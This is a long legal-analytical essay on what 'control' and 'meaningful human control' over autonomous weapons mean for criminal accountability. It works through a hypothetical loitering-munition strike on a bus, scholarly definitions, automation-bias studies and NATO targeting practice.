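### What a prosecutor could prove

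Goal-directed control works best on the question of proof, because code, test reports, mission settings and orders can all survive the strike and often identify the people who wrote them. But these records most easily prove that those people shaped the munition's behaviour, which the defence would probably not dispute. Fault is harder to prove. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that inscrutable algorithms and unpredictable adaptation make it very difficult to prove intent or negligence by developers, military leaders or the people who deploy the weapon.

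Smith's list would help if armed forces had to complete it before launch and include the error rate they would tolerate. A court could then see who had accepted the 29% error rate, or that nobody had calculated it.

### Capacity, exercise and success

Some of the confusion arises because "control" can mean three things: the capacity to direct or stop something, the exercise of that capacity, or success in making the thing do what one wanted. A driver with their hands in their lap has the capacity to steer, and a driver who turns the wheel exercises it. A driver who turns the wheel but skids on ice has exercised it without success.

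Smith shows that legal rules often concern the capacity to control. Two road traffic treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. When states amended one of them to accommodate automated systems, they treated a driver as able to control the car if the driver could override the system or switch it off. They also accepted systems without an override if these met international vehicle regulations, so this capacity was not strictly necessary. In American securities law, Congress declined to define "control", and the regulator later adopted a definition based on having power, whether or not anyone uses it. The test of effective control in command responsibility likewise concerns what a superior was able to do.

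Bubnicki's definition refers to the exercise of control, because it describes an action aimed at a goal, whereas everyday phrases like "the fire is under control" refer to its success. In the bus case, the commander had the capacity to choose the area, the duration and the weapon, and exercised it before launch. After launch, nobody had the capacity to stop the munitions. The commander's control was not successful, because the munition that hit the bus did not do what the commander wanted.

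It is tempting to build success into the definition, since a weapon that kills the wrong people hardly seems controlled. But this has an awkward consequence:

1. A person controls a strike only if it achieves the result they intended.
2. Nobody intended to destroy the bus.
3. Nobody, therefore, controlled the strike on the bus.
4. If responsibility for a death requires control over the strike that caused it, nobody is responsible for the passengers' deaths.

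The argument applies to every unintended death, so control would ground responsibility only where somebody meant to kill the victims, which is where a prosecutor needs it least. A commander who took no care would escape responsibility just as one who took great care would, provided that neither wanted the bus destroyed.

Lundgren and Wood find a similar fault in definitions of autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, then a broken one is, strictly speaking, not an autonomous weapon, and a regulation that uses the definition does not cover it. They fix this by defining such weapons by what they can do "if properly functioning". A similar fix would define control by the powers a person had when the arrangement worked as designed, so that the person would still count as having had control if it failed. That is sensible, but it again defines control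 by capacity without setting a minimum.

Dropping the requirement of success altogether creates the opposite problem by making the definition too broad. If some influence over the munition is enough for control, then everyone who shaped the munition controlled the strike, including people who did their work without fault.

### Control that somebody had a duty to exercise

A better approach is to ask what control each person was obliged to exercise. Smith notes that control matters in many legal questions where liability depends on a prior obligation. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it hits a cyclist, yet few people would accept that as a defence, because the driver had a duty to stay in control. The driver's lack of intent does not matter either.

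This works well for the commander. The ICRC holds that users must understand an autonomous weapon's sensors and target profile, and its risk of error, malfunction or deception, in the circumstances of use. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. A commander who never asked how often the software flags civilian vehicles would have breached that duty. One who knew that 29% of flagged vehicles would be civilian could hardly claim that the strike on the bus was unforeseeable. The ICRC (2026) adds that people cannot delegate these legal determinations to machine processes, so the commander could not argue in defense that the software was supposed to sort the vehicles.

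The programmer is a harder case. Some of the duties to take precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it is not obvious that someone who wrote matching software years earlier did either. The official took part in a legal review that the state was obliged to conduct, but that does not automatically make the official personally liable for a poor one. The operator was physically able not to launch, but was under orders and may not have known the error rate. Asking about duties therefore distinguishes between four people whom goal-directed control groups together.

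The approach succeeds where the engineering definition failed, but mainly because the law of precautions supplies the standard of conduct. Control theory can still help a court establish what each person could have adjusted, which matters because it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do the impossible. Even a proven breach of the standard is not a crime without the required mental element.

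The duty also needs its own standard for how much a commander must foresee, because nobody can foresee everything a weapon will do over two hours.

### Predictability as the minimum

Several scholars have tried to set the minimum by how well people can predict what the weapon will do. Hua's *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) discusses two such proposals.

Alan Schuller's test is whether a weapon's compliance with humanitarian law is reasonably predictable. If it is, in his view, programming alone can be lawful control, and nobody needs to approve or supervise individual strikes. The weapon needs to be predictable only in ways that affect compliance. For instance, its route around a hill can be unpredictable as long as its choice of targets is not. Schuller also says people must never hand over a lethal decision so completely that they can no longer ensure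 that compliance is reasonably predictable.

Peter Margulies proposes "dynamic diligence". A weapon should trigger human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and people should be able to override its learned behaviour at any time. If the weapon can do the job as well as a person or better, Margulies thinks the law requires only the capacity to intervene, not its exercise.

In the bus case, the munitions fail Margulies's test because nobody can override them after launch, but they could pass Schuller's if the commander had good evidence that they would not attack civilian vehicles.

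With the error rates above, they would probably fail Schuller's test too, even though the software is statistically very predictable. Over many missions like this one, it will flag an average of 3.8 civilian vehicles per mission, but nobody can predict which ones. A standard that required only predictable behaviour would allow a weapon that made deadly mistakes at a steady rate. Schuller's version is better because it requires predictable compliance. Still, the law does not treat every honest mistake as a violation, so a court applying the test would have to decide how many mistaken strikes are consistent with compliance, because the word "reasonably" does not specify a number.

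Hua favours Schuller's approach over Margulies's but finds it incomplete. When a person and a machine share control, whether the weapon complies depends partly on what the person does, and Schuller does not explain how to account for that. Hua also considers reasonable predictability too low a standard. If engineers can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, Hua argues, the principle of military necessity requires them to aim for the best achievable level of predictability. Under that standard, a state could be faulted for accepting a 2% error rate when it could have achieved 0.2% with no military disadvantage. But the standard sets no minimum, because even the best achievable level may be too low.

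Hua argues, against Margulies, that the power to override could lead to more deaths. In Hua's example, a self-learning weapon plans a strike that will kill ten civilians, and a supervisor overrides it in favour of a target that looks more obviously lawful. The example works only if the second strike kills more than ten civilians, but Hua writes "less than ten", presumably by mistake. The example also assumes that the weapon's forecast was right. Margulies treats this as an empirical question in each setting, which seems safer.

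More fundamentally, Hua doubts that humanitarian law requires any minimum of human control. The duty to take constant care exists to spare civilians, and Hua thinks human supervision matters only as far as it contributes to that. If Hua is right, the lack of a minimum in the engineering definition is not simply a defect, because the law may not set one either. The ICRC reads the law more strictly. It regards using a weapon as unlawful if the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, and compares such use to "blind firing". SIPRI finds common agreement that such unpredictability can seriously impede compliance, but continuing debate about whether it can be a criterion for prohibiting designs or uses, partly because so much depends on context.

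Miller rejects the idea that control stops at some level of unpredictability. A weapon that learns may be harder to predict, which reduces human control without necessarily ending it. Miller suggests that critics who say such weapons lack meaningful control really mean that the remaining control is morally unacceptable. Whether they are right depends on several facts: whether the weapon can learn during a mission, how destructive it is, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data are and whether civilians are nearby. A small drone over trenches that civilians left long ago might be acceptable, while the same drone over a busy road might not. (Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can stop after launch in any case, which would rule out the munitions in the bus case.)

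Miller also argues that leaders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable are morally responsible for the wrongful harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share in that responsibility. This is persuasive as an account of moral blame. A person who releases a tiger in a town square is to blame for the injuries even if nobody could have predicted whom it would bite. However, Miller presents the argument as one about moral responsibility and acknowledges that a legal gap may remain.

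*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to quantify the minimum level of control. It scores a state's control over a cyber weapon on five dimensions: the state's ability to understand the weapon, predict its behaviour, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. It then compares a weighted total with a threshold. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is a design choice that no court has adopted, and reports finding no published survey of experts that would supply matching weights. A weighted total is also a problem for a court because a high score for auditing may offset a low one for prediction, even though good records of the strike on the bus would help the prosecutor without having protected the passengers.

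### The landmine

A landmine is a useful test of the definition because it is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be. Its designer sets a rule, such as "explode if the weight on the plate reaches a set value", and the soldier who lays it chooses where the rule will operate. In Bubnicki's notation, the rule is a control algorithm, *u* = Ψ(*w*), where *w* is whether the weight has reached the set value and *u* is whether the mine explodes. People have shaped the mine's behaviour toward a goal, so goal-directed control seems to imply that the mine is under human control when a farmer steps on it twenty years after the war, even if everyone who made or laid it is dead.

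A defender could exclude mines by requiring feedback, either to the person or within the machine, but both versions have problems. The programmer of a loitering munition receives no feedback during the mission, so if feedback to the person is essential, programming no longer counts as control and McFarland's main argument fails. If feedback within the machine is enough, a mine is excluded because it explodes once and never detects the result, which has little to do with responsibility. A mine that adjusted its own sensor for the weather would have feedback, but it would be no easier to hold anyone responsible for it.

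The more consistent reply is to accept that the mine is under control and deny that the control is adequate. McFarland's stricter standard of meaningful human control allows this, and few would object to the result. But "control" then excludes hardly any weapon that people have designed, so whether a weapon is acceptable depends entirely on what counts as "meaningful".

States have used the word differently in rules for mines. The ICRC points to a 1907 convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which required mines to be designed to become harmless when their user loses control over them. In this usage, a person can lose control of a weapon that still works exactly as its designer intended. A mine that breaks loose from its mooring has the same author and the same rule for when to explode, so its control has not changed by the engineer's definition. But the navy that laid it no longer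 determines where it is, and it can drift into the path of ships.

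## Control as a person's judgment over each attack

Campaigners for meaningful human control think that a person has to judge each attack, and that setting a machine's goals is not enough. In their view, nobody decides what an autonomous weapon will strike after launch, much as nobody decides which ship a sea mine will strike once it has drifted from its mooring.

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note had described the move from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on its own sensor readings as "only a small technical step", and had said that this could be legal. Article 36 replied that people always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, and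 that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". Its position rules out goal-directed control as a standard, however good the software is.

### What the early versions require

Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks and listed three requirements:

- Information: operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested each object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
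- Action: an operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea for delegates to the UN weapons talks. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantial sense. They then name four elements:

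- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The requirement of timely intervention is loose. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person, so an automatic abort might satisfy the requirement. Roff and Moyes are stricter about the level at which people must exercise control. In their view, a general's order for a whole campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it, because someone has to apply legal judgment at the tactical level.

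In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wanted a definition that fits how armed forces already fight. A year earlier, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" and be able to abort any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If people have rarely had this kind of control in war, lacking it does little to distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

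Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what they are shooting at. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, and that design, testing and training must give them effective control over how they use the weapon.

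On this version, a weapon such as a "fire and forget" missile can be under control even if nobody can stop it after launch, as long as its operator understands how it behaves in a given environment and where it fails. Wood later developed a full account of control as limits set before launch.

| | Article 36, 2013 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate | Sufficient to ensure lawfulness | Accurate |
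| Human act | Positive act to start the attack | Informed, conscious decision | Action while the information is still relevant |
| Stopping the weapon | Not listed | Not required | Potential for timely intervention |
| Technology | Not listed | Designed and tested for effective control | Predictable, reliable, transparent |
| Accountability | Part of control | Result of control | Part of control |

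The last row creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to base legal responsibility on control. If accountability is part of what "control" means, a prosecutor cannot show that someone had control without first showing that they were accountable, so the argument is circular. Horowitz and Scharre avoid this by treating accountability as a consequence of control, so that people who decide consciously and with enough information are answerable for their decisions.

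The phrase is also ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the control, as in the light bulb example, or the human, since a supervisor who cannot read a radar screen is of little use even with a working stop switch. The human could be the operator, the designer, the government that permits the weapon, or even the people near it, who could protect themselves better if they knew what its sensors respond to. The control could be over a system's training data, the inputs it receives in use, or the resulting strikes. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, urged anyone who uses the phrase to say what is being controlled.

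Roff and Moyes welcome this openness because it leaves room for negotiation, but it makes the phrase harder to apply in court. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) finds that "meaningful human control" is not yet a clear and enforceable standard. It notes that even the 2013 paper uses the phrase in two ways, as a duty on governments and as a test for which weapons to prohibit.

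### Five levels, from a person's choice to a program acting alone

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale that makes the demand for control more concrete. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, use a slightly modified version:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
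| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects and attacks according to the mission goals | Nothing after planning and activation | Off the loop |

Only levels 4 and 5 describe autonomous weapons as defined here, because at the other levels a weapon cannot attack until a person has acted. The munitions in the bus case are at level 5.

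The scale ranks arrangements of control but doesn't measure how carefully anyone thinks. An operator at level 2 who always picks the first suggestion contributes less than an alert supervisor at level 4. A weapon's level also depends on how precisely people define the mission. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini place the attack at level 1 because a person has already identified every target. They are much more wary of the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" for whatever targets it can find, because they think the missile then makes the targeting decision. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser, since the autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

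### Strict levels by default, with listed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that most definitions fail because they apply one formula to every weapon. A Dutch proposal, which locates control in the planning stage, would permit a munition to loiter over a town for hours. A rule that someone must approve every shot would prohibit defences against incoming rockets that few people object to. They start instead from three roles that a human controller has to fill:

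- Fail-safe: the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive civilian harm.
- Bearer of accountability: the person's involvement secures the legal conditions for holding someone responsible.
- Moral agent: a person, and not a machine, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people had chosen during planning, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems like Phalanx and Iron Dome. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason to keep them at level 1 or 2. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful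 control unless the weapon's area and time of operation are so limited that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

Under these rules, the munitions in the bus case would be unlawful even if an operator approved each strike. They loiter above roads that civilians use, so the default would still require level 1 or 2.

The proposal is more useful to a court than the phrase alone because it specifies who must do what for a particular weapon in a particular place. Its categories still need care, because airliners may pass over high seas that are empty of civilians, for example. No treaty contains such rules, so at present they are a recommendation to states rather than a standard that a defendant could have broken.

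### Why judgment over each attack might matter to a court

The strongest legal case for judging each attack comes from the wording of existing law. Article 36 (2016) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. International humanitarian law addresses human beings. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, and only the people who use it can apply the law.
2. The law attaches its judgments to attacks. The duties to take precautions and to call off an unlawful attack apply to each one, and the objective must offer a military advantage at the time.
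3. A person must therefore judge each attack on a specific objective in its circumstances. A machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgment and some means of acting on it.

This argument does not depend on how well machines recognise targets, so better software would not answer it.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that if a weapon picks its targets independently, the operator is not directly liable for its choice. The commander usually escapes liability as a superior too, because nobody could have prevented or punished what the machine did. But if a person chooses when the weapon fires on a target, a court can hold that person directly liable. Article 36 adds that investigators would probably start from that person's decision, even if they later traced the fault to a malfunction or bad information.

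A responsible person is much easier to find if somebody has judged each attack, but even without that judgment, a court could still examine the commander's decision to launch munitions with a known error rate. Human Rights Watch's point about superiors is weaker than it looks, because command responsibility would not cover a munition, however closely someone supervised it. An operator who approves a strike in good faith is easy to identify but may lack the mental element of any crime.

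The argument also depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several targets, and Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. At the error rates used earlier, the software in the bus case flags about 13 vehicles over two hours. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander judged it at launch and may have satisfied the requirement. If each dive is a separate attack, the law required up to 13 judgments, and nobody made any of them.

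Article 36 worries that autonomy will encourage the broad reading of "attack", so that one legal judgment covers an ever larger area and period. It hopes that a requirement of meaningful control will counter this. But a rule about control over "individual attacks" does not define how large an attack can be, so states would have to add limits on time and area.

### A ban under another name?

Critics suspect, with good evidence, that meaningful human control is a way of banning autonomous weapons without saying so. Human Rights Watch says that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control, and counts a state's call for a ban as a call for meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that the arguments for a ban and for meaningful human control largely coincide. Article 36 even suggested defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that lack the necessary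 human control, so that by definition no such weapon would be under adequate control.

The strength of the objection depends on the version of the human judgment requirement. Horowitz and Scharre's version would permit many autonomous weapons, including some that nobody can recall. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version would prohibit nearly everything at level 5 but allow some defensive weapons at level 4. A requirement of human judgment can also restrict how people use a weapon while leaving the weapon itself legal. As Human Rights Watch points out, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. A Claymore mine can be set off by a victim or by a soldier, and the ban does not apply when a soldier sets it off on command.

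A requirement that amounts to a ban is not necessarily bad, but campaigners should argue for the ban openly, as many do. The objection matters less after a death, when a court has to deal with a weapon that somebody has already used. A ban could also make prosecution easier. Human Rights Watch notes that if the law required control, a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if nobody died unlawfully.

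### Whether approval means anything

A more serious problem for accountability is that a person can approve a strike without judging it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias erodes a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. An operator at level 3 might approve a bad target because the software proposed it, and a supervisor at level 4 might fail to intervene because the system raised no alarm. In either case the person could, at least on paper, fill Amoroso and Tamburrini's role of bearer of accountability without acting as a fail-safe.

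The best-known military example is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Amoroso and Tamburrini present the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, while Horowitz and Scharre use them to illustrate how a machine's error might leave nobody responsible. Both could be right, since a crew may defer to a machine without doing anything a court would call a crime. But two incidents cannot show how often crews defer wrongly, or whether the same crews would have done better without the software.

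In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world and analysed well-known failures, including the shooting down of an airliner over Iran in January 2020. They conclude that decades of automation have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations, even though a human operator is formally in charge. This directly challenges Horowitz and Scharre, who cite the same kind of system as a model. At least 30 countries had such supervised defences by 2015, and Horowitz and Scharre thought that no workable definition could exclude them. Bode and Watts see long acceptance of these systems as part of the problem, because it lowers expectations of what a supervisor should do. Their evidence shows clearly how control can weaken, but a study of well-known failures cannot measure how often this happens.

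One of those failures also supports the opposite worry, that people can trust machines too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Such distrust of a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, means that a supervisor can make a strike worse as well as better.

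These cases mostly concern systems built long before modern machine learning. They are useful evidence about people under pressure but weaker evidence about current AI, which is often harder for users to understand and can make mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Each participant tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them worse supervisors than no introduction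 would.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This suggests that training helps but does not prove it, because cadets also differ from the public in other ways. Only 45% of those invited completed the survey, in a median of 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

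*Black Box Warfare*, a larger military study reported in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), found more distrust than deference. In two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting aid, 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations from the software reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. It is encouraging that people were most sceptical where a mistake would do the most harm. However, an explanation that increases people's trust in a system is only an improvement if the system is right.

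A reader of Schneier's post pointed out an apparent conflict. The same paper mentions reports that operators of Lavender, which Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza, approved many of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such quick decisions were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The dispute matters for responsibility because the operators may have been careless if the reports are right, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision was the commanders' choice of how much error to tolerate.

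None of the experiments reproduces a long shift in which an operator approves dozens of correct suggestions and then receives a wrong one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, gives reason to expect that the operator might miss it. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. By the same reasoning, improving the software would make errors rarer but also make the operator less likely to catch them. At the looser of the two settings described earlier, about one flagged vehicle in 3.5 is civilian, so an operator would soon learn to check. At the stricter setting it is about one in 22, and an operator might see two missions without a single mistake.

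There is a real risk that operators will approve attacks without judging them, but it is not inevitable. It depends on their time, training and workload and on what the screen shows them, all of which people in the armed forces decide.

### If an operator had approved the strike on the bus

Suppose the munitions in the bus case had a live link to the operator, who had to approve each dive. The operator approved the strike on the bus within a few seconds.

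The munitions would now be at level 3, and no longer autonomous under the definition used here. Whether the passengers would have been safer depends on how many of the software's mistakes the operator catches. The figures below assume that the munitions strike every vehicle the operator approves, and that errors are independent:

| Mistaken targets the operator rejects | Civilian vehicles struck, on average | Chance of striking at least one |
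|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 98% |
| Half | 1.9 | 85% |
| Nine in ten | 0.38 | 32% |

An operator who approves everything gives civilians no protection. One who catches nine mistakes in ten protects them as much as switching to the stricter software setting did, without necessarily missing more armoured vehicles. Assuming that the operator's errors are independent of the munition's probably overstates this protection, because smoke that confuses the munition's sensor may also blur the picture on the operator's screen.

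The legal position would change more than the physical risk. A court would have an identifiable person who approved this particular strike seconds before it happened, and probably a log of the time and the image. It could establish and prove who had control, when and over what much more easily than in the original case. It would still have to decide how much control was enough. If the log recorded approval after four seconds, it would show that the operator had an opportunity to judge the strike but perhaps barely used it.

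Responsibility for a hasty decision would depend partly on why the operator hurried. Thirteen requests in two hours average one every nine minutes, which leaves more than a few seconds for each unless they arrive in clusters. An operator who hesitates may also lose the target, since a bus travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds. If the commander's instructions or the design of the link allowed only a few seconds, the fault would lie partly with the people who set that limit.

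What the screen showed would also matter. If it showed a clear picture of a bus and the operator never looked, the failure resembles ordinary negligence. An operator who recognised the bus and still deferred to the software is harder to excuse, because they had the knowledge a human fail-safe is meant to act on. If the screen showed only the words "armoured vehicle" and a confidence score, the operator was in much the same position as the person with the light bulb. A court might still find it easiest to blame the operator, whose name is on the log, although the official who accepted that screen and the commander who relied on it had more power to prevent the mistake.

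## Control as limits set before launch

The operator who approved the strike on the bus had seconds to think, while the commander who planned the mission may have had days. Some writers conclude that people have their best chance to control a weapon before they release it. On the strongest version of this view, control can be complete at launch, so nobody has to watch the weapon afterward or be able to recall it.

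This view demands more than goal-directed control does. Besides giving the weapon a goal, the people who launch it must have narrowed what it can do enough to reasonably foresee the results.

### Limits on the weapon, the environment and the users

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, divide the available measures into three kinds:

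- Limits on the weapon's use restrict its targets, area, operating time and destructive effect, and may include a way to switch it off.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. A commander may use it only where there are no civilians, or keep them out for the length of the mission.
- Limits on how people and the weapon interact let a user supervise it and step in when necessary.

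Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining all three. They say users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular environment and must exercise judgment and intent in each specific attack. They therefore provide most of the tools for control before launch but do not accept that planning alone is enough.

The measures also depend on one another. A narrow target profile gives limited protection by itself, because it does not account for changes in an object's legal status. Planners can put a school or hospital on a no-strike list, but a list of fixed places does not protect a moving bus.

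Supervision needs a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely. The formula is *N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1, where *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry, and the added one is a safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that buys swarms because it is short of soldiers therefore has an obvious reason to exercise control before launch.

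### How the choice of area changes the risk

A commander can change the risk to civilians by changing the search area, without altering the software. Suppose the munitions in the bus case search a different area, where 100 of the 200 vehicles are military. The same software flags 95 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones on average, so the civilian share of flagged vehicles falls from 29% to about 2%. The stricter software setting described earlier reduced it only to 4.5% and missed more armoured vehicles.

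The share can mislead, though. It has fallen mostly because there are more military vehicles to find, and the software still flags two civilian vehicles on average. Civilians gain much more if the commander chooses a place with little civilian traffic:

| Area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | Civilian share of flagged vehicles | Chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle |
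|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original area | 10 | 190 | 3.8 | 29% | 98% |
| Heavy military traffic | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 87% |
| Little traffic of any kind | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% | 18% |

(The last column again assumes that errors are independent.)

Limiting the number of munitions is also a form of control. If the commander sends ten, and each destroys one flagged vehicle at random, they will hit an average of about three civilian vehicles in the original area and about 0.2 in the area with heavy military traffic. With enough munitions to strike every vehicle the software flags, the average in the heavy-traffic area rises to 2.

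### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who observed military exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, thinks that the debate concentrates too much on the moment when a weapon fires. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes the process that NATO forces use. Before it starts, the North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member states, sets political goals and approves broad sets of targets. Six phases follow:

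| Phase | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns political guidance into military objectives and tasks. |
| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy's systems, check the intelligence on each target, and check the target against the law and the objectives. The commander approves a list in order of priority. |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match each target with a suitable weapon or non-lethal means and estimate the harm to civilians. |
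| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to land, sea, air or special forces. |
| 5. Planning and execution | The assigned forces plan in more detail, take precautions, and then find, track and attack the target. |
| 6. Assessment | Staff examine whether the attack was effective and lawful, and the results feed into the next round. |

The phases overlap, and staff often return to earlier ones. In Ekelhof's view, target selection happens largely in phase 2, long before anybody fires. A ban on weapons that "select" targets in phase 5 would not cover software that shapes the target list in phase 2.

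Ekelhof's post on the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already checked the target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the bombs. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The pilot typically does not see the compound, and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

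A critic who looked only at the pilot might be reminded of the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof thinks we should ask instead whether the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions, and calls this kind of control "distributed control". Her argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a crewed aircraft guarantees human judgment at the moment of release.

The compound is a much easier case than the bus. People chose that compound and checked it before the pilot took off, whereas in the bus case they approved only a class of vehicles. Nobody checked the intelligence on the bus, because nobody had selected it. Ekelhof points out that forces also attack targets that turn up unexpectedly, and that people then go through largely the same steps more quickly. In the bus case, software carries out the steps that concern the individual vehicle.

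*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) concludes that armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed targeting steps like NATO's. People would still have to decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. This is hard to do for a two-hour mission over public roads, where conditions may change after launch.

### Wood's argument

The most direct defence of the strong version comes from Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

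1. Machines have no will and make no decisions. They turn inputs into outputs, so decisions about force remain with people.
2. Nobody fully controls outcomes, even with simple weapons. Wind can move a bullet, and a soldier cannot predict where each fragment of a grenade will fly, but soldiers still control their rifles and grenades.
3. Before launch, people can rule out many of the things a weapon might otherwise do.
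4. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee its results reasonably and to set suitable limits, it extends their will.
5. A weapon that extends its users' will is under meaningful human control, even if nobody can intervene after launch.

Wood gives most attention to the limits. Some come from the hardware, since a weapon with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others come from where and when the weapon is used. An anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, engine noise and ground vibration might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so a commander should keep it away from building sites, or use it near farmland only at night. Users can also change the target settings, for example by requiring matching readings from several sensors before the weapon strikes.

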